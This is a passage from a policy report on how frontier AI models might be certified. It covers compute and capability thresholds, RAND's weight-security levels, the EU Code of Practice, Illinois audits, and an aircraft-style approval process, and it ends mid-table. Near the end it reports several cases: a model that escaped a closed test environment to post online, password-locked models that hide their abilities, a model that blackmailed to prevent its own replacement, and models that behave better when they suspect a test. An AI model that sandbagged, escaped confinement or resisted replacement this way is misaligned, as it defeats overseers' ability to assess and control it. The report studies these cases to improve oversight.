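A different problem with Hassabis's benchmarks is that the standards body would update them as models improve. In Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, Hassabis said that open-source models could have today's hacking abilities, and far graver biological and nuclear ones, within 18 months. If the body had raised the qualifying score by then, some of those models might be exempt. A fixed score for each dangerous ability would keep them in scope, but the body would have to examine more models every year.

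### Intended use

Lawmakers could also exempt models built for harmless purposes, but the developer would declare the purpose, and others could still use a dual-use model for something else.

Existing laws use the related test of whether a model is general-purpose. SB 53 covers only models that are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. This leaves out specialised tools such as the drug-discovery system that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules. A computation threshold is unlikely to catch them either, since Epoch looked for biology models above 10²⁵ operations and found none. Intended use might therefore work better as a reason to include a model. A scheme could require a certificate for any tool that designs toxins or pathogens, however little computation it took.

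| Scheme | Training operations | Company size | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵, as a presumption | No test | Commission can designate models below the line |
| SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ | Over $500 million yearly revenue, for the heavier duties | No test |
| Anthropic | Over 10²⁵ | Over $500 million yearly AI revenue, or over $1 billion yearly AI research spending | Possibly later |
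| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessor | Over 10²⁶ | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending in three years | No test |
| Hassabis | No test | No test | Score on regularly updated benchmarks |
| White House | No test | No test | Classified tests of hacking ability |

### What the certificate covers

AI companies keep changing their models, whereas a helmet factory can make the same certified design for years. A certification scheme for AI therefore has to specify whether it certifies a version of a model, the developer, or a product that contains the model.

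A certificate for a single version of a model gives the clearest information about its safeguards, but the scheme then needs a rule for which changes require a new certificate. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm summary, explains that the EU counts all later training by the original developer as part of the same model. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training an earlier model, V3, so the EU rule would treat the two as one model. This does limited harm in the EU because developers there have continuing duties. Under a one-off certificate, however, the same rule would mean a developer could certify a modest model and then train it into a much more dangerous one without needing a new certificate.

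The FRONTIER Act handles this better in one respect. It treats a significant change in how a developer deploys a model as a "substantial modification" if the change calls for a new risk assessment, and gives publishing the weights as an example. The weights may be identical, but the company's filters no longer apply once they are published. Anthropic would require a new public report when a developer releases a model that is materially more capable than its earlier ones, or has materially weaker safeguards than a comparable one.

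Certifying the developer avoids some of these difficulties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* favours regulating companies, partly because researchers are working on models that keep learning while in use, which would leave no fixed version to certify. The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors would likewise examine a company's safety framework, management and monitoring. Certifying the developer also suits protection against theft, since one set of defences may protect many models. But a developer with good defences may still have models with poor safeguards, so a scheme meant to slow proliferation probably needs one certificate for the developer's defences and another for each substantially different model.

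Certifying every product would be a much larger job than certifying the models, because thousands of firms build products on a few models. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that in the EU, a model's developer remains responsible for the model, and the firm that builds a product on it is responsible for the product. This makes sense because a small firm that adds a chatbot to its website cannot investigate whether the underlying model can explain how to culture a virus. But the firm can give the model access to new tools or private data that the model's assessor may never have seen.

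### When another firm modifies the model

In the EU, a firm that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as went into the original. Even then, those duties cover only the modification. The European Commission wants most firms to be able to adapt models without a heavy regulatory burden.

This limit is very high for certification, because training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests takes far less compute. A third of 10²⁶ operations is 3.3 × 10²⁵, so a firm could alter a 10²⁶ model using three times the EU's own compute threshold for an advanced model and still not count as its developer.

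If the firm does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the limit for the most advanced models is a third of 10²⁵, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. Oddly, a firm altering a 10²⁶ model would therefore face a limit ten times lower than if it knew the original figure.

SB 53 appears to define a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or plans to use, enough computation to pass the threshold. If so, a firm that lightly fine-tunes another company's model would not count as a frontier developer.

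The developer of a closed model can refuse to let customers fine-tune it, or can test the results, so a scheme can reasonably hold that developer responsible for fine-tuned versions. Because open-weight developers lack this control, a certification law could instead require anyone who offers a version with weakened safeguards to obtain a new certificate, though this would have little effect on private users.

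### Start-ups and open-source projects

One objection to certification is that it would protect large companies from smaller competitors, partly because of its fixed costs. Much of the work, such as preparing documents and answering an assessor's questions, takes a similar effort whatever the company earns. A delay also does more harm to a start-up with only a few months' money left.

The EU's computation threshold does not by itself exempt smaller firms. Epoch's list of models above 10²⁵ operations includes two from the French company Mistral and two from Inflection, an American start-up.

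Few figures exist for the cost of certifying a frontier model, but budgets allow a crude estimate. Sexton (2026) argues in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, that CAISI needs at least $100 million a year to vet models properly, up from $15 million now. Epoch's projection implies about 20 new notable models above 10²⁶ operations in 2026. If CAISI spent the whole $100 million on them, vetting each would cost about $5 million.

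Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, so $5 million is roughly what it spent every hour. For a start-up that had raised $50 million, the same amount would be a tenth of its funding. The $5 million estimate leaves out the developer's own staff and the cost of protecting its weights from foreign intelligence services, which could be much higher.

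Supporters of certification reply that small companies can be exempted. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models built by start-ups and universities, and Anthropic's size test would exempt small companies even if they used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, legislators responded to opponents of SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

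The EU also excuses developers of free, open-source models from some of the paperwork, unless the model is among the most advanced. Few volunteer projects could afford to build such a model.

These exemptions address much of the objection, but not all of it. Hassabis expects the frontier label to carry prestige. If customers came to treat it as a sign of safety, a start-up with a less capable model might lose business for lacking a certificate that the law did not require.

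The exemptions also leave some dangerous models uncovered. Anthropic's chief executive said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch estimates that it took 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could afford to train such a model and remain far below Anthropic's proposed size thresholds. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023, so unless its other research costs were even higher, it would have fallen below the $1 billion research spending threshold it now proposes. As training becomes more efficient, companies will be able to train more dangerous models for the same money. SB 53 states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

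A scheme could narrow the gap by keeping a few duties for everyone above the computation threshold. SB 53 does this by requiring smaller frontier developers to publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. The European Commission can go further and designate individual models below the threshold, but it first has to learn that a model exists and is unusually capable. If a small company publishes the weights before anyone outside has tested the model, a designation may come too late to stop it spreading.

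## What a security standard for AI requires

Once a law covers a developer, an assessor needs a standard to check the developer against. The usual starting point for protecting model weights is a 2024 study by RAND, an American research organisation. Standards for preventing misuse are much less developed.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) draws on interviews with about 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It lists 38 methods that could help someone steal a model's weights, including cracking passwords, bribing employees and breaking into a building with guns. The experts estimated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. RAND then defined five security levels (SLs), one for each class.

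A defensive measure generally belongs to the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could realistically use the method it blocks. The levels are cumulative, so a developer at SL3 must also have every measure in SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try many targets at random | Multifactor login, access logs, basic staff training |
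| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that makes weights hard to copy, joint approval for sensitive access, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
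| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Unlike SL2, SL3 requires protection against threats from the developer's own staff. RAND calls these insiders one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. At SL4, the developer can no longer rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware for its most important defences. It needs, for example, confidential computing, in which special hardware protects the weights even while the model is running.

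SL4 also includes a physical limit on how fast data can leave. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes, whereas an answer to a user is short. A thief would need more than 11 days to take one terabyte through a connection limited to one megabyte per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought they would be extremely useful and put little burden on honest users, while others thought they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

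In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve. Nobody could yet use off-the-shelf products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Developers would probably need help from the national security agencies, and some of the work, such as redesigning data centres, could take years.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some believed the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. A certifier could therefore base an SL2 certificate on widely accepted practice, but would have to choose which experts to believe before issuing one for SL4. RAND also warned that its lists were not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

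### What has grown out of the levels

RAND's later *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies the same method to the techniques developers use to build better models. It identifies 44 ways to steal these techniques and proposes five more levels. They are harder to protect than weights because an employee can pass some of them on in a brief conversation. A developer could therefore keep its weights safe and still lose the know-how a rival needs to train a similar model.

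In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who led the 2024 study, proposes a national effort to reach the top level of the scale. Nevo also expects AI models themselves to help attackers with fewer resources.

Establishing which level developers have reached is harder. Anthropic, for instance, uses its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) records that the company deployed Claude Sonnet 4.5 under ASL-3. Despite the similar name, ASL-3 is not on the same scale as SL3, and a company's description of its own defences does not certify them.

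Some developers may also have lacked basic protections. According to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, researchers at AI companies sometimes kept model weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common. A developer that allows this does not meet SL2, however good its other defences are.

Developers have a legitimate reason to publish little about their security, since a detailed account would help attackers. This strengthens the case for an assessor who can examine the details in confidence and publish only the result. In 2026 the public has no such result, and cannot tell from a label like ASL-3 which of RAND's categories of attacker a developer could stop.

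### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed official text is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Its drafters assumed it would concern only the roughly 5 to 15 companies with the most advanced models on the EU market. These companies must comply with the AI Act, but signing the Code is optional. According to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), they may demonstrate compliance in other ways, and the Commission could enforce the rules from August 2026.

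A company that signs must first set a "Security Goal" naming the kinds of attacker it intends to withstand, which must include insiders and non-state outside attackers. It must then meet 25 objectives, each with a corresponding measure. For example, to keep track of every copy of the weights, it must maintain a register of all the devices and places that hold one. It must also encrypt stored weights, check the background of staff who could access them, and confine its models so that they cannot copy themselves out.

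The list does not match any one of RAND's levels. Filtering email and installing software updates promptly are ordinary good practice, while RAND asks for confidential computing only at SL4. The Code also qualifies some of the more demanding measures with the words "as appropriate".

The company chooses which attackers it aims to defend against, although it has to consider how capable its models are and will become. Two companies with equally dangerous models could therefore choose different goals and both meet them. An assessor could confirm this without establishing that the two companies were equally secure.

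The Code requires a signatory to get regular independent security reviews only if its own expertise is inadequate, and the wording seems to leave that judgement largely to the company. The company must also describe its goal and defences in a report to the Commission's AI Office by the time it releases the model. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 working days after release. The office may therefore receive the description of the defences only after the model's release.

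Signatories are exempt from protecting a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense as long as a thief would gain only what is already public. Epoch AI estimates that open models lag closed ones by four to six months, so many closed models could qualify within about half a year. But the exemption refers to capabilities in general. A closed model might fall behind on most tasks and still be better at virology than any open model, and a sound standard would still require protecting it.

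### A European baseline

The European standard EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), has a much broader scope. It covers AI models and systems in general, except those that academics build only for research. Its 13 principles span a system's life from design to disposal. Among other things, organisations should identify and protect their assets, secure their supply chains, test their systems, install updates, and dispose of old data and models properly.

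techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* traces the standard partly to a British government code of practice, which was voluntary. The standard does not appear to bind anyone by law either. EVS (2025), Estonia's standards body, lists no EU directive or regulation in connection with it. A customer could still demand it in a contract, or a government could refer to it in a law. ETSI has a companion document on how to evaluate a system against the standard, so an outside assessor would have somewhere to start.

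Many of the threats that concern ETSI have little to do with proliferation. They include data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into a model's training data, and attempts to make a model leak personal information it learned in training. A bank installing a chatbot should care about both, but a baseline that suits the bank is unlikely to be enough for a frontier developer targeted by a foreign intelligence service.

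### Illinois and its auditors

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The Act closely follows the definitions in California's SB 53 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), so its main duties apply to the same large frontier developers.

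The law takes effect in January 2027, when large developers will have to file a disclosure statement to operate in the state. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* gives the same date for the duty to protect weights. But the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* begin only in January 2028.

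The framework must describe how the developer protects "unreleased model weights" from unauthorised changes or transfers by its own staff or outsiders. It must also explain how the developer uses national and international standards. The Act does not specify which attackers the developer must defend against or which defences it must use. A developer that violates its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

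The audit rules are stricter. The auditor and the developer must have no financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. Every year, the auditor must see all the material reasonably necessary for the job, though the developer can insist that the auditor read it on the premises and take no copies. The developer must then publish the report with sensitive parts removed.

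But the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has complied with the Act, including its own framework. An auditor could apparently approve a developer that promised modest defences and delivered them. Approval is useful evidence that a company keeps its word, but it does not establish that the defences would stop a crime syndicate from stealing the weights.

The Act's reporting rule leaves another gap. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. A developer that discovered a theft could therefore keep it from the state until someone used the model to hurt people. Anthropic's proposed 15-day deadline for reporting any theft of a covered model's weights is much better suited to slowing proliferation.

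### Guidance from the National Security Agency

Members of the US Congress have proposed turning to an agency that knows more about state hacking, the National Security Agency (NSA). The Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer (2025), in *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation*, announced a House bill that would direct the NSA to write an AI security playbook covering vulnerabilities, threat detection, physical and digital defences, and emergency plans.

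ExecutiveGov's *Bipartisan Senate Bill Seeks Enhanced Protection for Sensitive AI Systems* describes a companion Senate bill. It concerns models whose theft could severely harm national security, such as those that match human experts in hacking or in work related to biological weapons. The NSA would have to visit facilities, consult experts and recommend ways to protect both the weights and the design of such models. It would report to the congressional intelligence committees 180 days after the bill became law and again a year later, each time with a public version.

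The bills give these duties to the NSA, not to developers. A company could ignore the playbook, and no assessor would check whether it had followed the advice. Even so, the guidance could cover attacks that are missing from the public record. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public, so a committee that relied on published cases would underestimate those attackers. However, the NSA might not want to publish its best information, so an assessor might need a security clearance to apply the full guidance.

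### "Do X" or "withstand Y"

A standard can prescribe measures or set an outcome and let the developer decide how to achieve it. The same aim, limiting who can copy the weights, looks quite different in the two forms:

- **Prescriptive rule:** No more than 30 named employees may have access that lets them copy the weights. Two of them must approve each copy, and the developer must review the list every six months.
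- **Outcome rule:** No employee acting alone, and no criminal group using an employee's account, can remove a usable copy of the weights.

The figure of 30 is only an illustration, but some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce access to the low tens of people. Others thought that unnecessary or impractical. The industry is already familiar with requiring two people to act together. *Foundational Security Practices*, guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, includes it among the basic principles.

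An assessor could check the prescriptive rule in a few days by comparing the list of names with the permissions on the servers, reading the log of past copies, and asking one employee to try to make a copy alone. A second assessor who repeated these checks should get the same answer.

Under the outcome rule, the assessor must show that theft cannot happen. The obvious test is to hire skilled people to attempt it, but they may fail only because they were unlucky or not skilled enough. If each of *n* independent attempts has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*, the same expression used earlier for several developers.

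If each attempt had a 26% chance of success, ten in a row would still all fail about 5% of the time. After ten failures, the assessor can therefore rule out only success rates above roughly 26% with 95% confidence. To rule out rates above 5% with the same confidence, the assessor would need 59 failures in a row. Few developers would allow 59 serious attacks on their data centres, and even then the assessor would learn little about how an attacker more skilled than the testers would fare.

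This problem gets worse at higher security levels. A private firm may be able to imitate a criminal gang, but it can hardly imitate a state that has stockpiled secret vulnerabilities for years. A clean record is also weak evidence of security because, according to RAND, most intrusions by sophisticated groups go undiscovered for years.

Prescriptive rules have the opposite weakness. A developer may obey the rule about 30 employees and still leave an old copy of the weights on a badly protected server. The rule may also become obsolete because it covers only people. A developer may now let AI agents work with an employee's permissions, and an agent that could copy the weights would not appear on the list. The committee would have to notice this and amend the rule, whereas the outcome rule could cover agents if the committee replaced "employee" with "insider".

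Certificates issued under outcome rules can also become outdated, even if the wording of the rules remains sound. If Nevo is right that AI will strengthen weaker attackers, defences that stopped a criminal gang in 2024 may not stop the same gang in 2026. A certifier would have to repeat the assessment whenever attackers improved substantially, which adds to the cost.

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares specific rules with broad principles, such as a duty to make AI "safe and secure". Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. Principles are more adaptable but cost more to enforce. The paper recommends that governments start mostly with principles, supervise developers closely and build up their own expertise, then add more rules over time. This recommendation assumes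 that many safety practices are still immature and that developers are best placed to improve them.

That assumption holds better for some parts of weight protection than for others. Experts already agree on most of the measures in SL1 and SL2, so there is little reason to delay making them rules. A standard could require these measures of every covered developer and add rules that specify outcomes for the more dangerous models, where experts disagree about the best defences.

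The EU Code already combines prescribed measures with security objectives. A signatory may replace most of the listed measures with alternatives that achieve the same objective, but must justify the change to the AI Office. This lets good engineers improve on the list while preventing others from ignoring it. However, the Code does not set a common standard for which attackers developers must defend against. RAND warned that organisations that define their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of good security. A certification authority could avoid this by deciding which attacker each model must be protected against, based on the model's dangerous capabilities, and then letting the developer choose some of the defences.

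### A standard for safeguards against misuse

The study behind the security levels doesn't cover misuse of a model through ordinary access, so a standard for safeguards has to start almost from the beginning. The EU Code requires safeguards to withstand deliberate attack, including attempts to trick the model or retrain it. It pairs 25 security objectives with measures, but for safeguards it only lists examples, such as filtering training data, monitoring requests and limiting early access to approved users.

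A certifiable standard would need to state which harms the safeguards must prevent and how much help a model may give. The definition of catastrophic risk in Illinois's Act offers a possible test. It includes expert-level assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but excludes information that is available elsewhere in much the same form. The exclusion is reasonable, since refusing to repeat what is in a textbook does not protect anyone. But a model may help a novice most by choosing the right facts from a hundred public sources and correcting the novice's mistakes. The Act does not give assessors the rule they would need for such cases.

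The standard would also have to describe the attacker, as RAND's levels do. A safeguard that stops a novice with one account and an afternoon may not stop a team with several months, a thousand accounts and a biologist. The standard would need to set a permitted failure rate too, because no filter is perfect and attackers can try again. If a safeguard failed once in 1,000 independent attempts, someone who made 1,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A low failure rate per request therefore gives little protection unless the developer also notices the repeated attempts and closes the account.

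Safeguards can also fail by blocking legitimate requests. A model that refused every question about viruses would pass a test of refusals but be useless to a hospital. The Code encourages methods that reduce biological risk without unduly limiting biomedical work. A standard would therefore also need to limit how often a model may refuse legitimate requests. This is especially difficult for hacking, because a defender and an attacker may ask for exactly the same code.

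Finally, the standard would have to specify which version of the product to test and set a deadline for repairs, because someone will eventually find an attack that works, and others can copy it within hours after it is published.

Protecting a model's weights is easier to standardise than preventing misuse, partly because it falls within ordinary computer security. RAND could borrow from existing American government standards for sensitive information and cloud services. Theft is also clearly defined, because a thief either obtains a usable copy or does not. Misuse is a matter of degree, and people who agree on the facts about a model's answer may still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

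Safeguards are easier to test in one respect, however, because an assessor can send a model thousands of requests in an afternoon without damaging anything. The assessor can therefore easily run the 59 trials that would be impractical against a data centre. The hard part is choosing requests that resemble what a capable attacker would try and deciding which answers count as failures.

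## How a model is assessed before release, and by whom

*Certified Safe* (2024), the most detailed design for certifying frontier models, begins the assessment before training. If testing started only once the model was finished, thieves might already have copied the weights, and the developer would have spent so much on training that it would fight hard against a refusal. The design adapts the procedure that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new types of aircraft.

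### How an aircraft gets its certificate

A maker such as Boeing or Airbus shows the FAA its plans early. After the maker formally applies, it and the FAA agree on a certification basis, which lists every requirement the aircraft must meet. Most requirements come from federal regulations, and many are very specific. For example, emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and a flight attendant must have a way into the cockpit if the pilots become incapacitated. When a design has features that the regulations do not cover, the FAA adds special conditions. It set 32 for the Airbus A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft.

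The maker then plans a test or analysis for each requirement. It tests parts and prototypes, on the ground and in the air, and submits the results. FAA staff check the results, and FAA pilots make their own evaluation flights. In the agency's terms, the maker "shows" compliance and the FAA "finds" it. Once the FAA has found compliance with every requirement, the maker may build and sell aircraft of that design. The FAA can still ground every aircraft of the type if a fault appears later, as it did with the Boeing 737-9 MAX in early 2024.

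*Certified Safe* points to the results of certification in American commercial aviation, where it counted only two deaths between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. Certification deserves only part of the credit, because pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers also keep passengers safe. The American figure also excludes the 346 people killed in Indonesia and Ethiopia in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

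### The same procedure for a model

In the AI version, a new federal agency supervises five phases, and the developer needs the agency's approval to move from one to the next.

In the first, informal phase, the developer describes the model it has in mind, and the agency says which features would be hard to prove safe. The developer also reports how much computation it plans to use, and smaller projects leave the process at this point.

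Before training begins, a board of agency officials and independent experts takes charge of the assessment. The developer tells the board how the model will work, what data it will learn from and where it will be trained. The agency checks that the data centres can withstand the attackers who would want such a model, an approach similar to RAND's security levels. This check is the main protection against theft during development.

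The developer must also predict how well the model will score at several points during training, with a margin for error. It has to pay for protections it does not need if the prediction is too high, and the agency may interrupt the training if the prediction is too low.

During training, the developer saves unfinished versions of the model, called checkpoints, and tests each one. When a score falls outside the predicted range, the developer has to revise its later predictions, and the agency may demand stronger security. If a model already matched the best in the world a third of the way through training and seemed likely to improve much further, the board could order a pause.

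Meanwhile, the two sides write the certification basis and the plan for testing each requirement. One requirement might be that a person with no training in biology cannot use the model to produce a listed toxin. The plan could call for testers to try to get around the model's refusals, and for an experiment comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet. Regulators of aircraft and drugs normally settle such plans before testing begins. Training a model takes months, so planning during training avoids some of the delay.

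Once the model is finished, the developer runs the agreed experiments and uses the results to argue that it has met each requirement. The agency gets full access to the model, including its weights. It runs its own private tests and repeats a sample of the developer's experiments without saying beforehand which ones.

How well this deters cheating depends on the size of the sample. Suppose a developer submits 200 experiments and has falsified ten. If the agency repeats 20 at random, it has a 66% chance of picking at least one of the ten. For a 95% chance it would have to repeat about 50.

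If the model fails a requirement, the developer can retrain it and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission for a narrower release. If it passes, the agency issues a certificate that lists the permitted uses and makes all others illegal. In the last phase, the developer reports incidents, admits inspectors and retests the model as people discover ways to make it more capable. The agency can suspend the certificate.

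The procedure is thorough, but it suits a slower industry than that of 2026. *Certified Safe* assumed that a developer releases a new generation every one to two years. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about four months after Kimi K3. The agency would have to either treat many releases as minor changes or delay them.

The procedure also leaves a finished model in the developer's hands while the agency deliberates, and the developer's engineers could quietly start to use it. *Certified Safe* describes this as one of the hardest problems in the scheme. The main safeguard it proposes is to protect and reward employees who report such use.

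### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

Engineers understand the physics of flight well enough to reason from a few tests to many untested conditions. If a wing survives one and a half times the greatest load it is expected to meet, it will survive the smaller loads too. There is no comparable theory for language models, so an assessor who sees a model refuse a dangerous request in English cannot calculate whether it will refuse the same request in Welsh, or as the ninth step of a long programming job.

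Aviation regulators have decades of accidents to learn from. For commercial space launches, the FAA can require that expected casualties stay at or below 0.0001 per launch. Nobody has the data to calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. *Certified Safe* warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of writing standards as though no future disaster could be worse than past ones. A list of requirements drawn from experience would be short and would not cover the worst kinds of misuse.

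For proliferation, the most important difference is that aircraft failures are seldom caused by an adversary. If an aircraft has two independent systems for the same job, and each fails once in 1,000 flights, both will fail together about once in a million flights. Two filters on an AI model may look equally good in random tests, but an attacker who finds a way past the first can use it every time. The second filter is then the only protection left, and the attacker can keep trying to get past it.

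*Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements, and proving that a model meets them, among the challenges that could defeat the scheme unless much more research is done. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy go further. They would certify a developer's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a test result describes one model at one moment. Nguyen was the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at another US agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Their certificate would remain valid through frequent updates, but the public would learn less from it about whether the model on sale today can help someone build a weapon.

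### What tests can show

A test is more conclusive when it reveals a dangerous ability than when it doesn't. A model that fails to break into a simulated company network may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that testers try to bring out the model's worst behaviour with every method that users will have after release, including retraining if the model is open-weight.

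Tests of safeguards have a similar limit. Suppose assessors make 3,000 independent attempts to misuse a model, and the safeguards stop them all. The method used earlier for attacks on a data centre gives the highest failure rate, *p*, that would still leave a 5% chance of this clean record:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.001

If 3,000 attempts produce no failures, the assessors can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. (The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts.) But a rate of 0.1% would still mean 1,000 failures in a million attempts, and attackers can automate their attempts as easily as assessors can. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the assessors would need about three million attempts without a failure.

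The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what real attackers will do. Three thousand rewordings of one trick provide little more evidence than a single attempt. If the assessors divide their 3,000 attempts equally among ten methods and none succeeds, they can put the failure rate for each method below about 1%. They would have no such limit for an eleventh method, perhaps one invented a month after release, even if they had made three million attempts with the first ten.

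In 1937 an American drug company's laboratory approved a new liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance. Nobody tested whether it was poisonous. It contained a chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Repeating the flavour test, even 3,000 times, would not have detected the poison.

OpenAI had a milder surprise of this kind in 2026. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) describes an unreleased model that could work on a task for a long time without supervision. The company's existing evaluations had missed its dangers. The model was instructed to post a result on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but OpenAI was running it in a closed environment without access to the wider internet. The model spent an hour finding weaknesses in that environment, broke out and posted the result. OpenAI concluded that it had to watch the whole course of a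 task, because a harmful plan can consist of steps that each look harmless. An assessor who only asks a model single questions would miss such a plan.

### Models that behave differently under test

A manufacturer can design a product to deceive an honest laboratory. Volkswagen fitted 11 million vehicles with software that reduced their emissions during laboratory tests but not in normal driving. Repeating the tests would not have exposed this, since the cars would have passed again. American regulators learned the truth in August 2015, when an employee disobeyed supervisors and told them.

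A dishonest AI developer could do something similar. *Certified Safe* cites research on "password-locked" models, which imitate a weaker model unless the user's message contains a secret password. The developer could have the agency test the model without the password, and give the password to its own staff or favoured customers.

A model may also behave differently in tests without its developer intending it. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes an experiment in which Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it could blackmail a manager to prevent its own replacement. The model chose blackmail in 55% of the trials in which it wrote that it believed the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was probably in a test. The two groups of trials may have differed in other ways, so this does not prove that suspecting a test made the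 model less likely to choose blackmail. But an assessor who saw only the second group would have thought the model far better behaved. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warned that models were becoming better at telling tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A model that underperforms when testers measure its abilities may get a certificate meant for a weaker one. Safeguard tests can also mislead a certifier, because a model that refuses more often when a request looks like a test makes its safeguards seem stronger than real attackers will find them.

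Assessors can make it harder for a model to hide its abilities by disguising tests as ordinary work, for instance by copying the style of real customers' requests. If they have the weights, they can briefly retrain the model on a task to see whether it already had the ability. The checkpoint predictions in *Certified Safe* may also help, because a finished model that scores far below its forecast should be examined again. None of these methods can prove that a model has no hidden abilities, which is a good reason to keep testing it after release.

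### Who assesses and who decides

Axios reported that Amodei wants an agency like the FAA, but Anthropic's written framework is looser than aircraft certification. The developer would test its own models but would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly, starting within six months of the law's enactment. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and unredacted reports, question the company, and publish a review, including whether it disagrees with the company's risk assessment.

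These reviews cover risk reports that appear at least every six months. The framework does not expressly require each release to wait for one, so a model could be on sale for months before an outsider publishes an opinion on it.

Anthropic offers lawmakers several options for giving an agency the power to block a release. The agency could intervene if a required report was missing, if the evaluator was unqualified, not independent, or given too little time or access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could then fine the developer, forbid it to release further covered models until it fixed the problem, or in extreme cases restrict a model already in use.

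Lawmakers could also limit the agency by making it go to court for each of these remedies, or by forbidding it to act on its own view of the risk. The second limit could be a serious weakness. If an evaluator wrongly declared a model safe, an agency that knew of the mistake could act only if it found fault with the evaluator's qualifications, independence, time or access.

Hassabis would give the work to a single private body. His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers, is funded by the industry and is supervised by a federal agency. AI companies would provide most of the new body's funding, but most of its board members would be independent. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release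 it in the United States.

Hassabis expects the body to write its first tests in consultation with the developers and later to build secret ones, so that nobody can train a model to pass them. This final stage would be much closer to aircraft certification than Anthropic's proposal is. How to reach it is unclear, because Hassabis does not say who would decide that the tests had proved effective. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, accepted the practical case for a voluntary start but said the plan needs a precise route to mandatory testing.

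OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 assigns testing to CAISI, the American government's testing centre. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, points out that the evaluation would be mandatory but that CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without waiting for the result. An understaffed agency would therefore not delay releases under this plan, although it would delay all of them under *Certified Safe*.

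| Design | Who tests the model | Who decides | Does release have to wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
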